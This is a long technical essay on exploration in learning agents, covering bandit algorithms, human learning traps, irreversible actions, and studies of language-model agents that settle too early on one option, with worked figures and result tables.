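Leike and Hutter chose their prior to make the agent fail, and a real agent is unlikely to have one so closely tied to a single policy. But a belief in disaster much weaker than 99% can also stop an agent from exploring. An agent that already earns 0.5 per round won't deviate if it thinks the chance of permanent ruin is above 50%, because it would then expect to earn less than 0.5 by deviating.

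Leike and Hutter suggest adding deliberate exploration or optimism, which would correct a false fear but would lead the agent into a real danger. To find out whether the danger is real, a designer needs evidence from outside the agent's own record, such as a simulation, a reversible trial, or the experience of others who took the action.

### The hot stove effect

People also avoid things after a bad experience and so never find out that they were wrong. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then won't sit on a cold one either. They use it to question the common explanation that people and organizations avoid risk and resist change because they dislike them. Repeating whatever worked in the past is enough to produce the same behaviour, because options with variable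 results are more likely to give a bad first impression.

The bias can arise even when people don't give up on an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who merely choose an option less often when they think it's worse. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and many people eat there once. Those who get a good meal return nine times, and those who get a bad one return once. On average, the first group then believes that 55% of the meals are good, and the second believes that 25% are. If the groups are the same size, the average belief is 40%, below the true 50%, even though everyone has counted their own meals correctly.

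Averaging ratings or pooling reports from several agents will give too low a result if those with bad experiences stopped collecting data sooner. In this example, weighting each person's estimate by the number of meals they ate largely removes the bias, giving 50%.

### Learning traps

People who generalize too broadly can fall into a trap even without bad luck. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a *learning trap* as a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. In their task, as described in *Discussion of “Limits of Learning”* (Bordalo, 2025), participants saw packages that differed in features such as colour and shape, and decided whether to open each one. They lost 1 for opening a package that was, say, both blue and square, and gained 1 for opening any other. If they left a package closed, they got 0 and didn't find out what opening it would have earned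 them.

Someone who opens a few blue squares may decide that blue packages are bad and stop opening them. Every package they open from then on pays off, as the rule predicts, so "blue is bad" is a decoy in the sense of Slivkins and colleagues. Seeing a variety of packages doesn't help, because the person never opens the blue ones that would disprove the rule. If the four combinations are equally common, this person earns 0.5 per package, while someone who avoids only blue squares earns 0.75.

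People who saw results only for the packages they opened mostly attended to one feature, while those who saw results for every package attended to both. Rich and Gureckis introduced changes that they expected to help, but people kept falling into the trap.

Bordalo doubts that missing information is the whole explanation. In an experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, participants knew how common a disease was and how accurate a test for it was. In each round, they saw a test result, predicted whether the disease was present, and then learned the answer. Many kept ignoring how rare the disease was for up to 200 rounds. Participants who weren't given these statistics formed more accurate beliefs, perhaps because they paid more attention to the results.

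For the package type of trap, however, there is direct evidence that the information people collect determines whether they fall into it. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) gave a similar task to adults and to children aged 4 to 7. Participants put blocks on a machine to find out which earned a reward and which brought a penalty. The blocks had spots or stripes, in black or white, and only one combination of pattern and color brought a penalty. Liquin and Gopnik first tested 42 adults, who fell into the trap as expected. The children tried more of the blocks and were better at learning the true rule.

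Like the adults, the children predicted that blocks resembling one that had brought a loss would do the same, but they were more willing to try them anyway. When Liquin and Gopnik then gave each group the kind of evidence that the other had typically collected, each group learned like the other. The children's exploration had a drawback, though, because they were less efficient than adults at using what they had learned to earn rewards.

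### Persisting after early success

Early success may keep people with a failing option even when they can see it failing. In *Confidence Freeze*, Zhang and He (2026) had 99 people choose repeatedly between two options. In ten practice rounds, one group won 90% of the time and the other 60%. In the next 50 rounds, one option won 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these odds swapped four times without warning. Participants rated their confidence every three rounds.

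After the first switch, people who had the easy practice rounds took an average of 3.2 losses in a row before changing options, compared with 1.8 for the others. Over the whole experiment, 80% of the easy-practice group had at least one run of four or more losses without changing, compared with 65% of the other group. Zhang and He also found that when a person's confidence had dropped by at least two points on a seven-point scale after a loss, the easy-practice group stayed with the same option 38% of the time, compared with 12% for the other group.

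Unlike the people who avoided blue packages, these people were getting the evidence they needed, and their confidence ratings suggest that they noticed it. An auditor who saw only those ratings would think they were adapting, but one who saw only their choices might think they still believed in the option.

Two changes seemed to help. Showing people the history of their results reduced the average run of losses to 2.1. In another experiment, prompting people to pause and reflect on their strategy reduced it to 2.3, compared with 3.4 without the prompt.

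These numbers may be unreliable. The paper's abstract gives 6.2 losses in a row where its results give 3.2, and some of the statistics for checking that the groups were otherwise alike were never filled in. Large drops in confidence occurred in only 2.6% of the relevant rounds, so the comparison between 38% and 12% probably rests on fewer than a hundred cases. The difference in how long people persisted has better support, because it draws on far more of the data and the group without prompts in the later experiment showed much the same persistence.

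## Choosing a rule for exploration

A greedy agent gets stuck because nothing makes it retry an option that did badly early on. An exploration rule makes it retry such options, either at random or by favouring those it has little data on.

### Three rules, one history

Suppose option A has succeeded in 6 of 10 tries and option B has failed in its only try. A greedy agent would choose A.

The simplest exploration rule is *epsilon-greedy*. With probability $\epsilon$ the agent chooses at random among all $K$ options, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest average reward so far. It therefore chooses that option with probability $1-\epsilon+\epsilon/K$ and each of the others with probability $\epsilon/K$. With two options and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent chooses the one with the higher average 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time.

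An agent that uses *upper confidence bounds* (UCB) judges each option by the top of the range it considers plausible. In the standard version, UCB1, which Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out, the agent chooses the option with the highest score

$$\text{average}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $n_a$ is the number of times it has tried option $a$. A high score means that the option has done well or that the agent has hardly tried it. After 11 rounds, A scores 0.60 + 0.69 = 1.29 and B scores 0 + 2.19 = 2.19, so the agent chooses B. (Success rates can't exceed 1, but only the order of the scores matters.) If B fails twice more, its score drops to 1.31, just below A's 1.32, and the agent returns to A.

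In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws one plausible success rate for each option from its current beliefs, then chooses the option with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each option with the probability it gives to that option being the best. If it starts out thinking all success rates equally likely, then after $s$ successes and $f$ failures its belief is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+f$. That is Beta(7, 5) for A and Beta(1, 2) for B. The chance that B's draw exceeds a given value $x$ is $(1-x)^2$, and averaging this over the agent's belief about A gives

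$$\frac{5 \times 6}{12 \times 13} \approx 0.19.$$

| Rule | A (6 of 10) | B (0 of 1) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Average 0.60 | Average 0 | A 95%, B 5% |
| UCB1 | Score 1.29 | Score 2.19 | B |
| Thompson sampling | Beta(7, 5) | Beta(1, 2) | A 81%, B 19% |

The rules also respond differently to further evidence. If B had failed ten times out of ten, Thompson sampling would choose it about once in 500 rounds, while epsilon-greedy would still choose it once in 20.

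### Random trials

Epsilon-greedy needs no model of uncertainty, but because it makes a constant share of its choices at random, it keeps losing successes for as long as it runs. If A's true success rate is 60% and B's is 50%, an agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ loses at least 5,000 successes over a million rounds by trying B. This is far less than the 100,000 it would lose by getting stuck on B, but the loss still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

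The obvious remedy is to reduce the share of random trials as the agent learns. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the schedule $\epsilon_t = K/(d^2 t)$, under which regret grows only logarithmically if $d$ is smaller than the gap between the best option and the next best. With $d = 0.09$, the agent in our example makes about 2,300 random trials in a million rounds. But a designer who doesn't know the gap might choose $d = 0.5$, and the agent would make only about 100. If it wrongly favoured B, it would try A about 50 times, too few to tell 60% from 50% reliably.

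If the share of random trials shrinks even faster, exploration can stop altogether. With $\epsilon_t = 1/t^2$, the agent has a 91% chance of making no random trials after round 10.

A designer who doesn't know the gap can shrink the share more slowly. Slivkins shows that a share of roughly $t^{-1/3}$ keeps regret to about $t^{2/3}$, whatever the gap, while UCB1 keeps it to about $\sqrt{t}$. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000, leaving aside constants and logarithms. The fixed schedule does worse because it ignores results, so the agent keeps testing options that results have already shown to be bad. In practice the choice of schedule may matter less. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) kept the share constant in its experiments because an earlier comparison had found no practical advantage in shrinking it.

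### How wide the bounds must be

The ranges in the previous section had a width of $\sqrt{\eta/n}$, and any constant $\eta$ left a lasting chance of the agent getting stuck. UCB1 sets $\eta$ to $2\ln t$, so an option's range slowly widens while the agent isn't choosing it.

Slivkins proves that this is enough, using a version with the total number of rounds $T$ in place of $t$. Each range then misses the true average with probability at most $2/T^4$. There are at most $T$ ranges per option and fewer than $T$ options, so the chance that any range ever misses is at most $2/T^2$. As long as none does, the best option's score is at least its true average $\mu^*$. If the agent chooses an inferior option $a$ instead, that option's score must be at least as high. But its score can't exceed its own true average by more than twice the width of the bonus. The gap $\Delta_a$ between the two true averages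 therefore satisfies

$$\Delta_a \le 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_a}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_a \le \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_a^2}.$$

The agent loses $\Delta_a$ on each of these tries, so it loses at most about $8\ln T/\Delta_a$ in total. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the agent tries B at most about 11,000 times and loses at most about 1,100 successes.

The regret bound that Banihashem and colleagues prove for optimistic agents shows why the width should grow with $\ln T$ and no faster. Apart from constants and a factor that depends on the gap, it has the form

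$$T e^{-c\eta} + \frac{\eta}{\Delta},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The first term is the cost of getting stuck and the second is the cost of exploring. If $\eta$ is constant, the first grows in proportion to $T$. If $\eta$ is a large enough multiple of $\ln T$, the first stops growing and the second grows like $\ln T$. Making $\eta$ larger than that only adds to the cost of exploring.

An agent can also use the same ranges to decide when to stop testing. In *successive elimination*, the agent tries all the options in turn and drops one when the top of its range falls below the bottom of another's. In our example the ranges still overlap, so the agent would keep both options.

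### Rules tuned for the average run

The bound for UCB1 is loose, so researchers have looked for rules that explore as little as possible. One is KL-UCB, which counts a success rate $u$ as plausible if $n$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed results and $u$ is at most $\ln t$. It performs very well on average but can have very bad runs.

Suppose A fails on each of its first $k$ tries. In round $t$, KL-UCB's upper bound on A's success rate is then $1 - t^{-1/k}$, which exceeds B's 50% only when $t$ exceeds $2^k$. After ten failures, which have a chance of about 1 in 10,000, the agent doesn't return to A until about round 1,000. After twenty, it doesn't return until about round 1,000,000.

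*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves that every rule tuned for the slowest possible growth in expected regret, including Thompson sampling, has a small chance of very large regret. For most rewards measured on a continuous scale, the chance that regret exceeds $x$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$. The most likely cause of very large regret is early bad luck with the best option. Such runs add little to expected regret because they are rare. For example, a 1 in $T$ chance of losing $T$ adds only 1 to the average.

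These rules are also sensitive to errors in their assumptions. If the best option's results are noisier than the designer assumed, expected regret can grow almost in proportion to time, even though the rule guarantees logarithmic regret at the assumed noise level. Results that depend on earlier results cause similar problems.

Fan and Glynn propose exploring more than the average case requires. If KL-UCB used $2\ln t$ instead of $\ln t$, an agent that had seen A fail ten times would return to it at about round 32. This change roughly doubles how often the agent tries inferior options, but the chance of a loss larger than $x$ then falls as about $1/x^2$ instead of $1/x$ when $x$ is large.

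*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to many more kinds of reward. When rewards can take only a few values, very bad runs can be somewhat rarer than $1/x$. For success rates of 60% and 50%, the formula gives about $1/x^{1.3}$. The paper gives the example of clinical trials, where a single bad run could expose many patients to an inferior treatment. A designer who will run the agent only once, or for whom one bad run would be serious, should accept higher average regret to make such a run less likely.

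### Thompson sampling and the starting belief

Thompson sampling tests each option with a probability equal to the chance the agent gives it of being the best, so an overprecise belief reduces testing. In the example, the agent's belief about B averaged one third after the failure. Suppose a second agent's belief has the same average but is as precise as if that agent had seen 28 results. The second agent has a 6.5% chance of trying B next, compared with 19% for the first.

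The difference grows as the agents learn about A. Once both know that A succeeds 60% of the time, the first still tries B in 16% of rounds, while the second tries it in 0.15%, or about once in 650 rounds.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, quantified this dependence for an agent with two options and two possible models of their rewards. If the agent starts by giving the true model a small probability $p$, its worst-case regret over $T$ steps grows like $\sqrt{T/p}$. Reducing $p$ from 10% to 0.1% therefore makes that regret ten times as large.

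The proof uses the fact that one divided by the agent's probability for the true model is a martingale, so its average over all possible runs never changes. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to damage a good starting belief much. The chance that the agent's probability for the truth ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most 1 in 10.

The usual guarantees for Thompson sampling assume a wide, uninformative starting belief, as *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out. If the starting belief is badly chosen, regret per round may never shrink to zero.

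In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) used GPT-4o, now an old model, to carry out the steps of Thompson sampling on a simulated customer service task. The model first listed possible causes of a customer's problem and gave each a probability, but sometimes the real solution wasn't on the list. When the researchers made sure that it was, and still let the model set its probability, the agent did far better than the other agent designs they tested.

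Arumugam and Griffiths also found that the random draws can be too narrow. In a problem with five options, they asked the model to draw plausible success rates. At the usual temperature of 1 (the setting for randomness in its output), many runs behaved almost greedily, because the draws kept favouring the option with the most successes so far. Raising the temperature to 1.2 produced better exploration. Prompting a language model for a random draw doesn't guarantee one, so a developer who uses a model in this way should count how often it chooses each option.

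### Optimism and overprecision

Optimism and overprecision have opposite effects on exploration, though people often describe both as overconfidence. An optimistic agent tries an untried option because it thinks the option may be very good, while an overprecise agent doesn't because it is sure it already knows what the option is worth. In the opening example, if the UCB agent's ranges were only 30% as wide as they should be, A would score 0.81 and B 0.66, and the agent would choose A.

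Some evidence suggests the same difference in people. Herz, Schunk and Zehnder (2014), in *How do judgmental overconfidence and overoptimism shape innovative activity?*, found that overoptimism was associated with more innovation and "judgmental overconfidence" with less. Judgmental overconfidence seems close to overprecision, though the two may not be identical.

Unwarranted optimism usually corrects itself, because the agent tries the option and sees the results. Suppose a greedy agent knows that A succeeds 60% of the time and believes that B succeeds 90% of the time, with as much confidence as ten results would justify. If B's true rate is 50%, the agent's estimate of B falls below 60% after about 30 tries, and it loses about 3 successes by not choosing A. If it holds the same belief as firmly as 1,000 results would justify, it needs about 3,000 tries and loses about 300 successes. Overprecision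 makes the loss a hundred times as large, but the agent still corrects its estimate eventually. An agent that is equally sure that B is worse than A never tries B, so it never learns B's true rate.

Pessimism doesn't help, because it marks down the options an agent knows least about. In the opening example, a pessimist would leave B alone.

The few optimists in the previous section protect the whole group of customers by trying the good option often enough to narrow its range for everyone. Even a pessimist then scores it above the bad option, so the whole group switches. A developer running many copies of an agent could therefore assign UCB to 5% of them and let the rest exploit. The copies would have to share their results, because the others couldn't judge from a recommendation alone how much evidence supported it.

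### When to explore less

Deliberate tests are less necessary when circumstances already vary enough to show how the other options would perform. They are also less worthwhile when each one takes a lot of resources or little time remains to use the results. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns that the method can do badly when time is short, because it may keep looking for a slightly better option when it already has a good one.

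Suppose an agent has 100 rounds and 1,000 options. The options' payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one try reveals an option's payoff exactly. Thompson sampling would almost always choose a new option, because at least one of the hundreds of untried options nearly always gets a draw close to 1. It would earn about 50 in total. An agent that explores only until it finds a payoff above 0.8, then repeats that option, needs five tries on average to find one and earns about 88 in total.

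*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) builds this idea into the rule, so the agent looks for a good enough option. Stopping early for this reason isn't premature convergence, but the designer needs to get the time horizon right. Over a million rounds, the same agent would lose almost 100,000 in total reward by settling for an average of 0.9.

### Actions that cannot be undone

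All these rules assume that the agent survives its tests and can go back to what it was doing before. UCB is particularly dangerous when this isn't true, because the less the agent knows about an action, the more UCB favours it.

Even a small risk of ruin can make an otherwise worthwhile test a bad choice. The agent in the first section had 200 choices left and expected a net gain of 3 from a test. Suppose the option it already knows yields 0.5 per choice, so ruin would lose it 100 in future rewards. The agent should then skip the test if the chance of ruin is more than about 3%. The risk also accumulates over repeated tests, and an agent that takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times has only a 37% chance of surviving.

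*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that tries to maximize its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and can ask a mentor what to do. It proves that, in general, any such agent either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough for an agent to learn in a setting without catastrophic risk, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

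*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent whose actions permanently change its situation. The agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, so a single answer from the mentor covers many cases. Its regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time.

These guarantees depend on a mentor who knows which actions are safe and an agent that can recognize an unfamiliar situation, which an overprecise agent may fail to do. If a model is as overconfident as the coding agents described earlier, its developer shouldn't let its stated confidence determine when it asks for help. It would be safer to require approval for every action on a list of irreversible actions.

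A simulation lets an agent make fatal mistakes without real harm, but it contains only the dangers its designer put in. If the designer leaves one out, the agent will learn to treat a dangerous action as safe. Simulation is therefore better for showing that an action is dangerous than for showing that it is safe.

The remaining option is a bounded trial, in which the designer limits how much a single failure can destroy. The agent might work on a copy of a database, or change one machine out of a thousand. Medical researchers can adjust doses or stop a trial early, and Slivkins lists both among the features of adaptive trials. However, it takes many trials without an accident to show that a risk is small. If an action has a 10% chance of causing an accident, there is a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 trials. Ruling out a 1% risk with similar confidence takes about 300 accident-free trials.

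### Environments that change

Logarithmic regret depends on the options staying the same. If they change, an agent that has stopped testing will miss the change, and an agent that gives all its past results equal weight will be slow to respond.

Suppose A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, and after a million rounds B improves to 90%. By then, UCB1 tries B only about once in 5,000 rounds, while epsilon-greedy with a constant 10% share tries it once in 20. The constant share that looked wasteful before is now an advantage. But the epsilon-greedy agent has about 50,000 old results for B, averaging 50%. It would need about 17,000 new ones to bring the average above 60%, which would take more than 300,000 rounds.

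If the agent instead kept only the last 100 results for each option, B's average would pass 60% after about 25 new tries, or 500 rounds. The agent could also multiply the weight of every old result by a number slightly below one in each round. In a UCB rule, this also steadily widens the range for an ignored option, because the evidence about it loses weight. With a factor of 0.99, the evidence loses half its weight in about 69 rounds.

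Forgetting old results makes the agent less accurate when the environment isn't changing. If it keeps only the last 100 results for each option, and the true success rates are 60% and 50%, the worse option will look better about 8% of the time. The right number of results to keep depends on how quickly the environment changes, which a designer can estimate by checking whether old results still predict new ones.

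Discounting old evidence also assumes that the recent past resembles the near future. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this assumption fails when other agents in the environment are learning too. Those agents change their behaviour partly in response to what the agent does, so its results go out of date as it acts on them. Meulemans and colleagues propose that the agent should predict how the others will change and choose its actions for that predicted future. For example, a seller whose competitors match every price cut would learn little from last week's sales about the effect of another cut, however little weight it gave to last year's sales.

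## Language model agents that commit too early

A designer can build an exploration rule such as UCB or Thompson sampling into an agent that chooses from a fixed list of options. A language model agent usually has no such rule, so it tests an alternative only if something in the task or in the record of its earlier work prompts it to.

### How a first guess steers the search

Suppose a shop's orders fell in March because of a fault in the checkout page, and the shop asks an agent to find the cause. The agent guesses that a price rise put customers off and searches for complaints about prices. It finds some, because customers complain about prices every month. It then looks up which prices rose most and writes a coherent report about them.

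Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but the search results are almost as likely under one explanation as the other. If a search turns up complaints 90% of the time when prices are to blame and 80% of the time when they aren't, each search that finds complaints multiplies the odds in favour of the price explanation by only 1.125, and four independent ones move even odds to 1.6 to 1. Comparing orders across web browsers might have shown which explanation was right, but the agent's notes contained no reason to try it.

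*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, found that GPT-5.4 had planned around the wrong goal from the start in 71–73% of the cases where its work didn't match the task. On database tasks, most of the GPT models' reasoning failures came from consistently applying wrong beliefs. In more than a fifth of its reasoning failures, Claude Opus 4.6 instead explored at length without carrying anything out.

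An agent that commits early to its first guess may be right. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, call early commitment premature only if it prevents a useful revision. Nobody can tell from a finished report whether it did, so researchers have turned to simpler tasks in which they know the best choice.

### Suffix failure in bandit problems

A *suffix failure* occurs when an agent never chooses the best option after some point in a run. Researchers usually count from halfway, so an agent with a suffix failure in a 100-round run never chooses the best option in the last 50 rounds. This is a sign of lock-in, so running the agent for longer is unlikely to help.

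*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main task, a model chose among five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in half of its ten 100-round runs. A greedy agent had them in 48% of runs, UCB in 2% and Thompson sampling in 1%.

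Total reward alone would not have revealed the problem after 100 rounds. On a scale from 0 (always pressing a worse button) to 1 (always pressing the best), GPT-4's median reward was 0.63 and UCB's was 0.55. GPT-4 did very well in the runs where it happened to settle on the best button, and 100 rounds were too few for the other runs to lower the median. In a test of 500 rounds, over 60% of GPT-4's runs had suffix failures, and its average reward was well below UCB's.

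Krishnamurthy and colleagues found only one set-up that worked on this task. It combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's tries and average payout, and a repeated instruction to reason step by step. Suffix failures occurred in 3% of its 40 runs, each lasting 200 rounds. When they replaced the summary with a raw list of results, the figure rose to 12%. Asking GPT-4 for a probability for each button, then using those probabilities to pick one at random, also prevented suffix failures. But the model then kept pressing all five buttons about equally often and made little use of what it had learned.

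Training can make a model both better at these problems and greedier. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen 2.5 models in four ways. One method taught the model to write out UCB's calculations, and the other three used reinforcement learning, with rewards for high payouts, low regret or choosing the same option as UCB. The table gives results for the larger model over 64 runs of 300 rounds, with five options.

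| Agent | Rounds spent on the best option | Suffix failures after round 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen after training, four methods | 80–86% | 4.7–9.4% |
| UCB | 81% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 79% | 0% |
| Greedy | 72% | 25% |

The model rewarded for copying UCB chose the best option most often but also had the most suffix failures. It had them in six runs (9.4%), compared with three for UCB, so that difference could be chance. The increase from zero is more convincing because it occurred with all four methods.

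The written reasoning of the model that copied UCB shows how it went wrong. In UCB's bonus, it nearly always replaced the total number of rounds $t$ with one more than the number of times $n_a$ it had tried the option:

$$\text{UCB: } C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}} \qquad\qquad \text{Learned: } C\sqrt{\frac{\ln (n_a+1)}{n_a}}$$

With $C = 0.5$, UCB gives an option that has been tried five times a bonus of 0.44 in round 50, which grows to 0.53 by round 300 if the agent doesn't try it again. The learned formula keeps the bonus at 0.30 until the agent tries the option again, which is the same fixed-width range that left earlier agents stuck.

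Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the training signal. UCB chose the best-looking option in 83% of its first 50 rounds and in 95% of all 300. A model rewarded for copying UCB can therefore get most of the reward by copying its greedy choices.

### Choosing between two peers

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested how a model chooses which peer to give a task to, a decision that agents in teams often face. The model had to assign each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, it saw both peers' records and a note in the prompt that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Choi and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

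UCB usually favoured the better peer while still trying the other. Each of the three models instead gave one peer nearly all of the questions in many runs, and often it was the worse peer. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models.

Ending up with the worse peer is weak evidence of a fault here, because 50 rounds are too few to identify the better one reliably. Even an agent that tried each peer 25 times would find the better one ahead only about three times in four. Asking the worse peer throughout a run also loses only five right answers. Choi and colleagues' other settings provide stronger evidence. When one peer was right 10% of the time and the other 50%, Qwen still often gave almost every question to the worse one, which loses about 20 right answers.

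### Results on newer models

Some newer models explore well in simple problems if the options have meaningless names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options and varied the options' names. In the version without noise, trying each option once was enough to find the best. When the names were random letters and digits, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had 15–16% of the maximum possible regret, about the same as UCB.

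When the names were misleading, with the best option called "Lowest" and the worst "Highest", Qwen's regret rose to between 71% and 90% of the maximum. Gemini mostly kept exploring, but its regret reached 56% when it recommended clothes and the names made the wrong item look suitable for the customer. Each condition had only ten runs, but these differences are large.

Qwen had reason to expect more from an option called "Highest", but it was wrong to rely on the name so heavily that it skipped an easy test. Models also explored much more when rewards were negative, even though the gaps between options were the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that models compare a reward with the scale they expect from training, so they treat a positive number as good enough.

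*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) tested more capable models on a harder problem. Each model acted as a scientist searching 160,000 possible proteins for the best one and was allowed 60 noisy measurements. It could use each measurement to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. One set of proteins was artificial, and another came from real measurements of a protein called GB1, with the names scrambled so that models couldn't recall the answer. The scripted rule in the table tries small changes to its current best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round.

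| | Re-tests, artificial | Value of final pick | Re-tests, GB1 | Value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The best possible value in each set is 8.76. On the artificial proteins, every model finished slightly behind the rule, though Karim and Keon chose the rule's number of re-tests after seeing which worked best. The gaps on GB1 are much larger, although GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the rule or better. DeepSeek tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements on GB1.

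The three models that re-tested most did so instead of exploring, because they had run out of new candidates to suggest. They still spent half or more of their measurements on re-tests when Karim and Keon removed the noise, so noise in the readings can't explain the behavior. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of ten untried candidates in each round, all three re-tested less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek improved their final picks on GB1 by more than three units. A summary of past readings or a description of how the artificial proteins worked changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points.

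Gemini 3.1 Pro committed too early in a different way. It tried many candidates, but in 78% of its runs on the artificial proteins it picked one it had measured only once. With this experiment's noise, single readings would rank a candidate worth 7.5 above one worth 8.0 about 27% of the time, while averages of four readings would do so about 11% of the time. Replacing Gemini's final round of measurements with re-tests of its top three candidates recovered only 23% of what it lost by choosing the wrong one. By then it had dozens of candidates with a single reading each and only four measurements left.

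All five models worked without tools or notes of their own, so agents with either might do better. Several developers have released stronger models since, and GPT-6.1 Sol's result on GB1 suggests that not every model has this fault.

### What agreement between runs can show

In real work nobody knows the best choice in advance, so agreement between repeated runs of an agent can seem like a reason to trust the result. Mehta and Datta tested a related idea by looking inside the model. They had Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, ten times each. At every step they recorded the model's *hidden state*, a long list of numbers it computes as it writes.

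They call the similarity of these hidden states across runs of one question *representational commitment*. If the states are nearly the same at step 4, for example, the runs have probably settled on the same approach. To measure how much the runs later varied, they used the spread in the number of steps relative to the average.

Runs tended to vary less when their states at step 4 were more similar ($r = -0.35$), and similarity accounts for about 12% of the differences in variability between questions. The correlation was stronger for Qwen 2.5 72B, and for Llama on another set of questions. It disappeared on the harder half of the HotpotQA questions ($r = -0.02$).

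Runs that read the same documents tend to have similar hidden states and to behave similarly, which explains much of the link between the two. Overlap in what the runs had read predicted variability better than hidden states did ($r = -0.63$), and hidden states added almost nothing after Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap. A developer who can't see a model's hidden states can therefore predict variability from what its runs read, with little loss of accuracy.

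Neither measure shows whether the answer is right. Average similarity was 0.90 on 62 questions that Llama mostly got right and 0.93 on 21 where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference well within chance. This overlap is less certain than those figures suggest, because some of the 21 answers may have been right. Llama was marked wrong on 23 of the 100 questions in all ten runs. In a later experiment, Mehta and Datta marked answers more leniently and found average accuracy of 92%, which means at most seven questions could have been wrong in every run.

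Even so, agreement between runs doesn't prove that an answer is right, because the runs can share a mistake. Suppose an agent misreads 10% of tasks, and every run of a misread task gives the same wrong answer. On the other tasks, each run independently has a 90% chance of being right. A single run is then wrong 19% of the time. Taking the majority answer from nine runs reduces this to about 10%, but more runs can't bring it below 10%. Agreement can rule out accidents that affect single runs, but disagreement is more informative, since at most one of several incompatible answers can be right.

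Making runs more consistent doesn't make them more accurate. Mehta and Datta added an instruction at step 3 telling the agent to commit to a strategy. Runs varied 28% less than with filler text of the same length, but accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% with neither. They advise against general use of the instruction because it could strengthen a wrong interpretation.

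Repeated runs are better used to decide which questions need more effort. A simple classifier used the hidden states of three partial runs to predict which questions would have variable runs, with an AUROC of 0.81. A developer could give those questions more runs or more evidence, but the answers to the stable questions would still need an independent check.

### Asking the agent to explore

The simplest remedy is a better prompt, but this has a poor record. The prompt in the two-peer test included a summary of results and a hint to explore, as the successful GPT-4 prompt had, but it didn't prevent early commitment. Karim and Keon found one wording that seemed to help, but the effect almost vanished when they repeated the test on new runs.

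Choi and colleagues also tested prompting in groups of agents that discussed questions. In one test, ten agents each held a different document, and only some were relevant to the question. The agents saw their past results and an instruction to balance exploration and exploitation. They still kept returning to the same peers, even though the agents holding useful documents changed from question to question. They did worse than agents that chose peers at random.

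Choi and colleagues give another, less convincing example, in which they say GPT-5 overcommitted to an early favourite. In a group with three smaller models, it consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 exchanges. But Qwen was the most accurate of the three before discussion, at 35% compared with 28% and 10%, so GPT-5 may have picked the best adviser even if it explored too little.

### Handing the choice to an algorithm

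A calculation can help an agent that knows it should explore but can't work out when. Choi and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time. They counted the runs in which Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| What Qwen received | Runs ending on the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 50% |
| The UCB formula | 23% |
| UCB scores from a calculator | 0% |

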